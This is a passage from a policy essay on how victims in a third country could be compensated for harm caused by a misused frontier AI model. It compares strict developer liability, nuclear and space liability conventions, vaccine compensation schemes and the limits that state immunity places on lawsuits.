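Most current proposals would make companies pay first. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the precedent of nuclear power and proposes making developers of frontier models liable without fault for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a fixed limit. Victims would claim only from the developer, so they would know whom to pursue. The limit would keep insurance affordable. The drawback for C is that losses above the limit would fall on the patients unless a government covered them.

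Tran considers how governments might help compensate victims. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability and its supplements, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, at least €500 million from national funds and at least €300 million from member states together. Tran also describes international programmes that compensated people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts. A similar programme would suit patients in C, who need money quickly and may never learn how B got the model. Tran does not propose a particular institution for AI, because rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement difficult.

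Even if some states agreed to a scheme, it might not cover victims in states that hadn't joined. Two nuclear liability regimes operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member of the other. If the United States and China led separate schemes for AI, C might belong to neither. A scheme meant for third-country victims would have to pay them whether or not their governments had joined.

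Proof is an obstacle at every stage. C may have to show which model B used, how B obtained it and what would have happened otherwise, even if B has deleted the records and A keeps its own secret. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume causation unless the defendant disproved it, but has since withdrawn it, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes. If all leading developers paid into a fund, that would avoid part of the problem, because C would not have to identify the model. But it would also weaken each developer's reason to be careful, unless those with poor security paid more.

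C's own courts could hear the evidence, but states are generally immune from suit in one another's courts over acts of government. In 2012, the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. If immunity covers claims as grave as those, a suit by C's patients over A's security rules or export licences is unlikely to succeed. The ICJ can hear C's case only if A has consented to its jurisdiction.

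The Space Liability Convention offers a partial way around these obstacles. The victims' government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, without first having to go through the launching state's courts. If the two governments have not settled within a year, either can demand a three-member claims commission, and the launching state cannot block it by refusing to appoint a member. The commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. Under such a system A could still refuse to pay, but the commission would have to publish its decision and the amount it thought A owed.
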